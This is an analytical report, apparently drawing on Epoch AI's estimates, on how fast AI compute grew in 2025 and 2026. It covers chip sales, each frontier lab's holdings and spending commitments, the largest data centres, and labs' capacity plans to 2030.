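These results are in H100e. Epoch AI also lists the number, rated power and approximate price of the Nvidia chips sold each quarter, so one can make the same comparison using four measures. The table compares sales in the twelve months to September 2025 with all earlier sales in the data, which go back to the start of 2022.

| What is counted (Nvidia only) | January 2022 to September 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | Ratio |
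|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4.7 million | 4.5 million | 0.96 |
| Price of the chips | $96 billion | $133 billion | 1.4 |
| Rated power of the chips | 2.8 GW | 4.2 GW | 1.5 |
| Peak 8-bit speed | 3.5 million H100e | 7.2 million H100e | 2.1 |

Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips in those twelve months than in the nearly three years before, but the newer chips had more than twice the total computing power. Its customers were switching from Hopper to Blackwell, and each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. Quarterly sales fell from 1.2 million chips at the end of 2024 to 1.0 million in the third quarter of 2025 but almost doubled in H100e, so all of that growth came from better chips.

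Jason Li's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents. It is meant to account for the memory and networking that H100e leaves out. Li models agents that each have a context of 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) already built up, and every new request adds about 1,000 more.

A context of that length takes up a lot of memory. The system stores the results of earlier processing in a cache so that the model does not have to process the whole context again at every step, and the chip has to read from this cache whenever it produces new text. More memory lets a chip hold the contexts of more agents, faster memory lets it respond to them sooner, and fast links let many chips share the work. The index accounts for all three, as well as how fast a chip can compute with shorter, less precise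 numbers.

On this measure, one GB300, a late version of Blackwell, has the agent capacity of eight H200s, the later version of the H100, but only about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of one H200. That gap explains why agent capacity grew so much faster than peak speed in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1, including uncertainty about chip sales), so the year added 3.6 times all the capacity that existed before it. iXBT reports that in mid-2026 Blackwell chips supplied 73% of the world's agent capacity but only half of its peak speed.

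The index is calculated from hardware specifications, so it does not account for how well software uses each chip or how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch AI compared the index with the actual performance of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the GB300 processed about half as much as the index predicted.

An error of that size affects the growth rate only if some chips fall short more than others. If every chip delivered half of what the index predicts, the world's agent capacity would be half of Li's estimate in both years, and growth would still be 4.6-fold. Li's growth rate would be too high if new chips fell short and old ones did not, perhaps because programmers have had less time to adapt their software to the new ones. If all Blackwell chips delivered half of what the index predicts and every other chip delivered the full amount, agent capacity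 in mid-2026 would be about 36% lower than Li's estimate. Even with no reduction to the previous year's total, which also included Blackwells, growth would be 2.9-fold. So agent capacity probably grew faster than peak speed, but how much faster is uncertain.

Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so additions are already growing more slowly than the total. The move from Hopper to Blackwell chips also brought an unusually large gain. In Li's model, a GB300 (Blackwell) has eight times the agent capacity of an H200 (Hopper), while a VR200 (Rubin) has about 2.2 times that of a GB300.

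## How much of it the frontier labs use

The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, but the frontier labs probably had access to less than half of it, so their compute could have grown faster or slower than the total. Epoch AI estimates each lab's compute separately, from evidence that ranges from good to very thin. OpenAI is the best starting point because it is the only one of the five labs to have published its power capacity for several years in a row.

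### OpenAI, from gigawatts to H100e

The data centres OpenAI rents had a power capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023. By OpenAI's count, capacity tripled to 0.6 GW in 2024 and reached about 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. OpenAI therefore added 1.3 GW in 2025, 2.2 times what it had at the start of that year.

OpenAI appears to round these figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so its capacity could have grown anywhere from 2.2-fold (0.25 to 0.55 GW) to 4.3-fold (0.15 to 0.65 GW) in 2024. Rounding matters less for 2025, when OpenAI added between 1.8 and 2.5 times the capacity it had before.

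To convert these gigawatts to H100e, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales outside China half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. By its figures for the power each chip needs, a gigawatt runs about 690,000 H100s or 480,000 GB200s. Because GB200s are faster, 480,000 of them equal 1.2 million H100e.

On these assumptions, OpenAI had about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells by the end of 2025, and the Blackwells supplied more than 60% of its computing power.

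| End of year | Power capacity (GW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per GW | Power added ÷ power before | H100e added ÷ H100e before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643,000 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917,000 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

In 2025, OpenAI added 3.5 times as much computing capacity as it already had, but only 2.2 times as much power capacity. Better chips account for the difference. Compute per watt grew by a factor of 1.25 in 2024 and 1.43 in 2025, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers, for an average of 1.34 a year. Counting what it already had, OpenAI ended 2025 with 3.2 times its earlier power capacity, and multiplying that by 1.43 gives about 4.5 times its earlier computing capacity.

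The gain per watt is calculated from the assumed chip mix rather than measured independently. If OpenAI received its Blackwells later than Nvidia's other customers, the true ratio is below 3.5. With no gain per watt, the ratio would still be 2.2.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate OpenAI's spending rate at the end of each year, then divided by the going price for an hour of chip time. This gives 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures, and 506,000 at the end of 2024, well above the 386,000 from the power figures. On the spending figures, OpenAI added 2.2 times as much compute in 2025 as it had at the start of the year. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they describe a particular date, whereas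 a year's spending has to be converted into a year-end rate.

Some of the remaining doubts affect the estimate of OpenAI's total compute much more than the estimate of its growth. If the gigawatts include cooling and other facility power, OpenAI had just over a million H100e at the end of 2025, rather than 1.74 million. The 2024 figure would shrink too, so the ratio between the two years would hardly change. Nvidia's annual report offers some support for the higher figure. According to the report, "one AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. With 1.74 million H100e, OpenAI would have been using about 13% of all the computing power Nvidia had sold.

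### The other four labs

Epoch AI published its estimates for all five labs in September 2026. The table sets them beside its estimates for a year earlier.

| Lab | End of 2024, thousand H100e (90% interval) | End of 2025, thousand H100e (90% interval) | Added in 2025 ÷ capacity before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 3.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 2.8 |
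| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 4.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) | 3.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 615 (551–700) | 2.0 |
| Sum of the central estimates | 1,466 | 6,127 | 3.2 |

By the central estimates, every lab added at least twice as much compute in 2025 as it had at the start of the year. OpenAI may have had the most compute, but its interval overlaps so much with DeepMind's that it is unclear which of the two had more.

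The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest because its parent company has disclosed the number of chips at its two Memphis sites. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had another 110,000 Blackwells. Together these chips amount to 554,000 H100e, and rented or smaller sites probably added about 60,000. The main uncertainty is whether part of the second phase of Colossus 2 was already running. In its documentation, Epoch AI puts the chance of that at one in three and estimates a slightly higher total of 635,000.

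For Anthropic, the central figure of 1.4 GW comes from OpenAI's memo to investors. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small because it was promoting its own lead in compute, as Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW and assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Anthropic's other chips. The result doesn't depend much on that assumption, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

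Data centers also give some evidence of how much computing power Anthropic uses. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, part of Project Rainier, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) by the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi that probably also serves Anthropic had about 200,000 H100e. Anthropic rents many Nvidia and Google chips as well, so a total above one million H100e is plausible.

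Google's and Meta's total holdings are fairly well known, but estimates of how the companies divide them are mostly guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and was running about 3.4 million of them. Half of the running capacity went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Businesses' use of Gemini probably took less than a million H100e, because Google was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in that market and Anthropic's entire inference capacity was probably under a million.

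Google's research budget suggests that DeepMind uses a large share of Google's computing power. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research, about 90% as much as OpenAI spent on research and development. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone took 40% of Google's computing power. If that is right, DeepMind's total could easily be over half, but that would leave almost nothing for search, advertising and Google's other AI systems.

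Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab used roughly half of them, plus about 90,000 that Meta rented. The evidence for an even split includes offhand remarks on a podcast by analysts who thought 50–60% of Meta's chips ran recommendation systems. Epoch AI calls the range "vibe-sy". The evidence is firmer for the end of 2024, when Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, so the lab's share was very probably above a fifth.

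These errors could change the comparison more for some labs than for others. If each lab had the most compute its interval allows at the end of 2024 and the least at the end of 2025, OpenAI would still have added 1.6 times its earlier compute, Anthropic 1.8 times and SpaceXAI 1.3 times. DeepMind and Meta's lab would each have added only 0.3 times.

That combination is unlikely for DeepMind and Meta's lab, though. Most of the uncertainty is about each lab's share of its parent company's chips, and if Epoch AI overestimated that share in one year, it probably did so in the other. Google's fleet of running chips grew 3.6-fold in 2025, so DeepMind's computing power would have failed to double only if its share had fallen by more than two-fifths. Meta's fleet grew 3.1-fold, so its lab's share would have had to fall by more than a third, in a year when Meta was hiring heavily for the lab and promising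 it "industry-leading levels of compute".

### Models that run on someone else's account

The estimates include the compute that cloud companies use to run Claude for their own customers, but leave out what Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's sales through its cloud partners' services used only about 10% of its compute in 2025. The partners' cut of the revenue was reportedly $360 million, from which Epoch AI infers sales of about $1 billion. That was between a fifth and a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, but the share of compute was smaller because most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training.

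Counting the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%, to 2.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the upper bound at 50%. Counting this compute affects how OpenAI ranks against DeepMind, but it affects OpenAI's growth only if Microsoft's use grew much faster or slower than OpenAI's own. The case for counting it has weakened since April 2026, when OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's revenue from the models.

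### Their share of the world's compute

The central estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, the world had about 16.5 million running, so the labs used 37%. By the same method, they used 29% a year earlier.

If chips take two quarters to install, only 12.6 million were running worldwide, and the five labs' 6.1 million would be almost half. But Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, which would lower the estimates for their labs and bring the five labs' share to about 45%. Using rougher figures, Epoch AI similarly estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI alone had 10–15% of the world's operating compute and that all five labs together probably had less than half.

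Ownership is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Smaller language model developers and companies that run freely available models or generate images and video use some of the compute that the five frontier labs don't.

The five labs' compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's running capacity grew 3.3-fold. The labs grew partly by taking a larger share of the total, which they can't do indefinitely.

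### Spending in 2026

We have no comparable estimates of the labs' capacity at the end of 2026, but Anthropic has disclosed what it spent on compute up to the end of September, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, updates the filing from which analysts took these figures.

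Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at $9.863 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to nearly $10 billion. The bill for the first nine months of 2026 was $18.808 billion, up from $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives $7.33 billion for all of 2025, about three times the 2024 figure. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $433 million for 2023.

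| Period | Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure | Spending ÷ all earlier spending since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | – |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | 2.5 |
| January to September 2026 | $18.81 billion | 1.8 |

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 1.8 times as much on compute as it did from 2023 through 2025. It spent almost as much in the third quarter alone as in those three years. If spending stays level in the fourth quarter, the 2026 total will be about $28.7 billion, or 2.8 times the three-year total. Including 2021 and 2022 wouldn't change that ratio much, because Anthropic was founded in 2021 with a first funding round of $124 million.

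Higher prices explain some of the increase. Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had booked and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Google's deal with SpaceX gives an idea of prices in late 2026. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month, starting in October, for 110,000 chips. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 on three-year contracts in August 2025.

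Most of Anthropic's compute is on older, cheaper contracts, so its average price has surely risen by less than that. Even if an hour of compute cost twice as much in 2026 as in earlier years, a full year's spending of $28.7 billion would buy 1.4 times as much computing time as all the earlier spending did.

The accounts also help explain why Anthropic's spending in 2025 seemed too low for its supposed 1.4 GW. Subtracting the first nine months' spending from the full year's leaves $2.95 billion, or 40% of the total, for the last quarter, so Anthropic's growth did come late, as Epoch AI suspected. At $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, $2.95 billion would pay for 0.8 to 1.0 million H100e running throughout the quarter. This is a little below the 1.19 million that Epoch AI infers from power capacity, but Anthropic was still growing during the quarter and may have paid less for its Amazon and Google chips.

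If the lower range is right, Anthropic added 3 to 4 times its earlier compute in 2025, rather than 4.7 times. The higher ratio compares a 2025 figure based on power with a 2024 figure based on spending, so part of it may come from the change of method. The filing doesn't resolve the question because it gives no figure in gigawatts and no breakdown by type of chip, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

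OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3-fold a year and Anthropic's about 4-fold, according to Epoch AI. The $16.3 billion OpenAI spent in 2025 was probably more than it had spent in all earlier years combined. Otherwise, it would have to have spent over $9.5 billion before 2024, but renting its whole fleet at the end of 2023 would have cost about $2.7 billion a year at $3 an hour, roughly the price of an H100 at the time.

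OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, 2.2 times its spending in 2024 and 2025 together. Unlike Anthropic's figures, which are for money already spent, the $50 billion is a plan.

SpaceXAI's growth in 2026 depends on whether one counts all the chips its parent, SpaceX, owns or only those SpaceXAI can use. Colossus 1 and 2 grew from 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025 to about 1.4 million by the middle of 2026, so SpaceX added 1.5 times its earlier capacity. But after Anthropic took over Colossus 1, SpaceXAI had at most about 1.1 million, roughly double what it had at the two sites at the end of 2025.

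### The largest single site

Estimates for individual data centres use different evidence from estimates for whole labs. For most sites, Epoch AI works out the power capacity from satellite images, building permits and company statements, then converts it to H100e based on the type of chip the owner usually buys.

| Date | Largest known AI data centre | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
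| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |

The seven-month doubling time comes from a line fitted to the records up to May 2026. On that trend, the record grows 3.3-fold a year, so the amount added in a year is 2.3 times the level at the start of that year.

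The fit uses only about ten points, and each has errors in both size and date. To test the effect of these errors, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations, randomly shifting the capacities and opening dates and picking the record holders again each time. The growth rates ranged from 2.3-fold a year at the 5th percentile to 5.1-fold at the 95th. Even the low end is faster than doubling every year. Epoch AI calls the range illustrative rather than a true confidence interval, since the data may also be missing a large site outside the United States.

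No site is likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when Google's Goodnight site is due to reach 2 million H100 equivalents. A site in Cedar Rapids is due to follow with 3.5 million, and Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million at the start of 2028. If Hyperion opens on time, the computing power of the largest site will have grown about 3.1-fold a year since August 2024, even with the pause before Goodnight. Epoch AI warns that delays are more likely than early openings.

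The labs' growth needn't slow if no site sets a new record for compute for a while, because they can spread new chips over several sites. The New Carlisle campus had the most compute of any site at the end of 2025, but it supplied only about two-fifths of Anthropic's total. OpenAI also uses several large sites, including Microsoft's in Atlanta and Wisconsin and Oracle's in Abilene, Texas. The size of the largest site matters more for training a single model, which is easier when all the chips are in one place. However, developers have already linked separate campuses on a smaller scale.

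## What labs plan to add by 2030

A lab can spread new chips over many sites, so its plans for total capacity are a better guide to its growth than the opening date of any one data centre. OpenAI's plans are the most specific. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it would have 30 GW by 2030, in the memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. OpenAI also forecasts internally that it will reach "low double-digit" GW in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW at the end of that year as an illustration.

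### OpenAI's path to 30 gigawatts

OpenAI had 1.9 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. Reaching 30 GW by the end of 2030 means multiplying that by 15.8 in five years, an average of 1.74-fold a year. Capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to reach 12 GW by the end of 2027, but only 1.36-fold a year over the next three years to reach 30 GW.

The table's computing capacity figures are calculated from power, assuming that OpenAI's computing speed per watt keeps rising 34% a year, its average growth rate for 2024 and 2025.

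| Period | Power capacity (GW) | Annual growth in power | Annual growth in computing capacity | Computing capacity added in a year ÷ capacity before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 (actual) | 0.2 to 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2026–2027 (plan) | 1.9 to 12 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 2028–2030 (plan) | 12 to 30 | 1.36 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2026–2030 (whole plan) | 1.9 to 30 | 1.74 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Under its own plan, OpenAI would add an average of 1.3 times its existing computing capacity each year over the five years. From 2028 on, it would add only 0.8 times its existing capacity each year, so its capacity would no longer double annually. To keep doubling every year until the end of 2030, it would need about 40 GW.

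That conclusion depends on what "by 2030" means. If OpenAI means the start of 2030, it has only two years to go from 12 to 30 GW, so its computing capacity would grow 2.1-fold a year and the doubling would last through 2029. It matters less what exactly "low double-digit" means. Computing capacity would grow 1.9-fold a year to the end of 2030 if OpenAI has 10 GW at the end of 2027, and 1.7-fold if it has 15 GW.

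The gain per watt could also be smaller than 1.34-fold, since that average includes the arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025. AI 2027 put the power needs of the world's AI data centres at 5 GW for 4 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 62 GW for 100 million at the end of 2027, which implies a gain per watt of 1.19-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's computing capacity would grow 1.6-fold a year after 2027.

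OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times. In April it said it would spend $600 billion on infrastructure through 2030, less than half of what it originally promised, as Tangermann notes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives a forecast of $665 billion from earlier in the year and a newer one of about $750 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported the newer figure on 22 July, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* ("Report: OpenAI expects to spend $750 billion on compute by 2030").

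If the $750 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and begins with the $50 billion planned for 2026, OpenAI's annual spending has to grow 1.57-fold a year, to about $300 billion in 2030. That is far slower than the tripling planned for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 30% more computing power each year. At that rate, the $750 billion budget would be just enough for OpenAI to double its compute every year (1.57 × 1.3 ≈ 2.0). The $600 billion budget would have allowed 1.9-fold annual growth.

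Both figures are based on the assumption that better chips will make compute cheaper for OpenAI. But the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

OpenAI has already found sites or suppliers for much of the 30 GW. In April it said it had secured 10 GW in the United States. It has since announced a 3.2 GW data centre in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*) and leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). If none of these overlap, they total about 23 GW.

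The $30 billion for Georgia probably leaves out the cost of most of the chips. It works out at about $9 billion per gigawatt, while industry estimates given by Satariano and colleagues put the full cost of the most advanced data centres, including servers, at $40 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt.

Some of OpenAI's largest contracts also include few details about timing. Its agreements with Oracle cover 6 GW, most of it still in development, according to 鲍 and 张. Amazon is to supply 2 GW of its Trainium chips under an eight-year, $138 billion contract. OpenAI has promised to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud but has not said when.

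### Anthropic's contracts

OpenAI said in its memo that Anthropic planned to have 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, so its power capacity would have to grow 2.2- to 2.4-fold a year. If its computing capacity per watt rose as fast as OpenAI's, its total computing capacity would grow 3.0- to 3.2-fold a year, which means adding 2.0 to 2.2 times what it already had each year.

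The memo probably understates Anthropic's plans. Some outside forecasters expect Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If they are right about Anthropic, it would need to grow only 1.2- to 1.6-fold in 2027 to reach the memo's figure. Such a sharp slowdown would be surprising given how fast Anthropic has been signing contracts.

Parekh reports that The Information, a technology news site, counted agreements for at least 14.8 GW between October 2025 and early September 2026. Amazon and Google account for 11 GW of this, spread over about ten years. This includes up to 5 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips and about 3.5 GW of Google's TPUs, according to an investor page by InterCapital. The TPUs are due to arrive from 2027 through 2031.

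If Anthropic has all 14.8 GW running by the end of 2030, on top of its original 1.4 GW, its power capacity will have grown 1.6-fold a year and its computing capacity 2.2-fold. Some of the capacity will arrive after 2030, so growth from these contracts alone would be slower. But the contracts are a minimum, since Anthropic has kept signing new ones.

Anthropic's IPO filing shows that the minimum amount it had agreed to buy almost quintupled in the first half of 2026, from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Over the same six months, leases it had signed that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion.

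Published totals for Anthropic's compute spending differ because they include different things. In October, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at $542 billion to $567 billion. MarketWatch reported $807 billion the same day by combining commitments with potential spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The first version of Anthropic's IPO filing left the total blank.

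In an amendment of 10 November, Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

The $70.7 billion is 3.2 times the $21.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the previous twelve months, and 2.4 times everything it had spent on them since the start of 2023. The contracts imply much slower growth after that first year. Payments would have to grow by only about 25% a year to total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

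Anthropic books most of its compute at least a year ahead, so the figure for the next twelve months should include most of what it will use, but the figures for later years leave out whatever it hasn't ordered yet. Anthropic also tends to secure buildings before it chooses the chips, as Global Data Center Hub notes, so some buildings it has leased for the late 2020s may still need chips that aren't in the total. So the slow growth in payments after 2027 isn't a sign that Anthropic plans to slow down.

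Not all of the commitments are firm. In the previous version of the filing, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, probably accounts for much of that amount. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, Tom's Hardware reports.

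That exit right could greatly affect Anthropic's growth in 2027. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once delivery is complete, which the companies expect in December 2026. If the $70.7 billion includes all of those payments, they make up around half of it. At the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, $3.1 billion a month would rent more than 900,000 H100e, three-quarters of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025.

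Anthropic can't easily leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It owes them minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity, and it can generally cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. But it records the expense as compute becomes available, so late delivery would lower its bill until the compute arrives.

The total excludes two Anthropic deals because neither has a fixed dollar commitment, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips from 2028 to 2031 and more than $20 billion with AMD.

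### SpaceX, Google and Meta

Elon Musk says he is "highly confident" that SpaceX can build 10 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027 (Barrientos, *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power*). SemiAnalysis considered this feasible if construction, permits, power and chip supply all went unusually well, and later raised its own projection for 2027 to about 13 GW. It estimates that about 3.6 GW is already under construction.

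Musk also said that two SpaceX facilities had 550,000 chips running in late September 2026, a figure nobody has independently verified. If the chips are Blackwells, they need about 1.2 GW. Even if SpaceX reached 2 GW across all its sites by the end of 2026, an additional 10 GW in 2027 would be five times the capacity it already had.

SpaceX builds quickly, but it has never come close to adding 10 GW in a year. SemiAnalysis estimates that the company added about 210 MW at Colossus 2 in 91 days, or 2.3 MW a day. Adding 10 GW in a year would take about 27 MW a day, about twelve times as much, so SpaceX would have to work on many such projects at once.

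According to SemiAnalysis, SpaceX plans to build as much data-centre capacity in about a year and a half as Google has built in its whole history. This comparison counts the power of whole facilities, including many Google ones that don't run AI. It is also a poor guide to how much compute SpaceXAI will have, because SpaceX rents a large part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Plans for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are harder to determine because most spending figures are for their parent companies. Goldman Sachs projects that Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle will spend about $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up 1.9-fold from roughly $400 billion in 2025, according to Satariano and colleagues. If each dollar also buys 30% more computing power, the five companies will add 2.4 times as much compute as in 2025, close to the 2.5-fold annual growth in additions worldwide.

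Meta's Hyperion site, due at the start of 2028, would have 3.7 times as much computing capacity as Meta's lab used at the end of 2025. Google's Goodnight site, due a little earlier, would have 1.3 times as much as DeepMind used then. However, either company could give its lab only part of its new site.

### Three projections of doubling

Peter DeSantis said Amazon has doubled its computing capacity since 2022 and will double it again by 2027. He was probably counting power, or servers of every kind, rather than AI compute. A doubling over four years is growth of only 19% a year, while chipmakers' cumulative sales of AI chips rose from about 0.3 million H100e in 2022 to about 32 million by the middle of 2026, so Amazon's AI fleet must have far more than doubled. The second doubling would still be much faster than the first, taking under a year and a half instead of four years.

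In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, as summarised by The AI Corner, Dylan Patel projects that OpenAI and Anthropic's AI capacity will triple every year while the world's doubles. The two labs would go from 2 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026 to 6 GW at the end of that year, 18 GW at the end of 2027 and 54 GW at the end of 2028. By then, he expects them to control most of the world's usable computing power.

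The starting figure of 2 GW looks too low. According to OpenAI's memo, the two labs had a combined 3.3 GW at the end of 2025, and tripling that each year would give 10, 30 and 89 GW. Patel may have been describing a single lab, since 2 GW is close to what OpenAI alone had and 6 GW is at the top of the outside forecasts for each lab at the end of 2026. The summary may also have simplified what he said.

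His estimate of 18 GW for the end of 2027 fits the labs' reported plans well, since OpenAI's 12 GW and Anthropic's 7 to 8 GW add up to about 20 GW. His estimate of 54 GW for the end of 2028 doesn't fit them. If OpenAI grew by the same percentage each year from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, it would have about 16 GW at the end of 2028. Anthropic would then need 38 GW, about five times the memo's figure for it a year earlier.

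Patel's conclusion about control doesn't depend on the exact gigawatts, though. If the two labs' compute triples each year while the world's doubles, their share grows by half each year, or 3.4-fold in three years. Epoch AI estimates that they had 15 to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. At that rate, they would have 51 to 68% by the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's own illustration, their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year instead of by half, reaching about 47% by the end of 2028. Whether the two labs have most of the world's compute by then therefore depends on a fairly small difference in growth rates.

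The third projection covers the whole world. In August 2026, Satariano and colleagues reported that there were about 20 million H100e "today" and that the number would double roughly every nine months, reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. They attribute the figures to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's count of 20 million chips sold is for the end of 2025.

If the world total doubled every nine months from that date, it would reach 320 million H100e by the end of 2028. To reach 200 million by then, it would need to grow only 2.15-fold a year, or double every 11 months. Starting from the 32 million sold by the middle of 2026, it would need to grow 2.1-fold a year. Chipmakers would still add slightly more each year than they had sold in all earlier years, but growth would be slower than it has been.

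The reported numbers are consistent if they refer to chips in operation and installation takes two quarters. The 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 would then all have been running by the middle of 2026. Doubling every nine months for the next two and a half years would multiply that number by ten. The 200 million is therefore a reasonable projection for running chips, but too low for chips sold if growth stays at its recent pace.

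### How an older forecast has done

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, is old enough to test. It predicted that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026, and 100 million by December 2027.

The forecast has been close so far. Its figure for the end of 2025 was 18 million H100 equivalents (H100e). By then chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million, and about 16.5 million were running. Total sales should pass 40 million H100e before the end of 2026 unless sales in the second half of the year fall by a third from the first half. If sales instead grow at the recent rate, about 40 million H100e will be running at the end of 2026 and about 100 million at the end of 2027, almost exactly as predicted.

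Part of this accuracy comes from two errors that cancelled out. AI 2027 started too high, putting the world's stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI's sales data add up to 6.9 million. It then underestimated growth, expecting the stock to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, when it roughly tripled.

AI 2027 also predicted that the leading lab's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. It forecast that the leading lab would have about 10 GW by December 2027, in line with OpenAI's "low double-digit" plan. At 12 GW and the assumed gain per watt, OpenAI would have about 20 million H100e, the top of AI 2027's range of 15 to 20 million for the largest labs.

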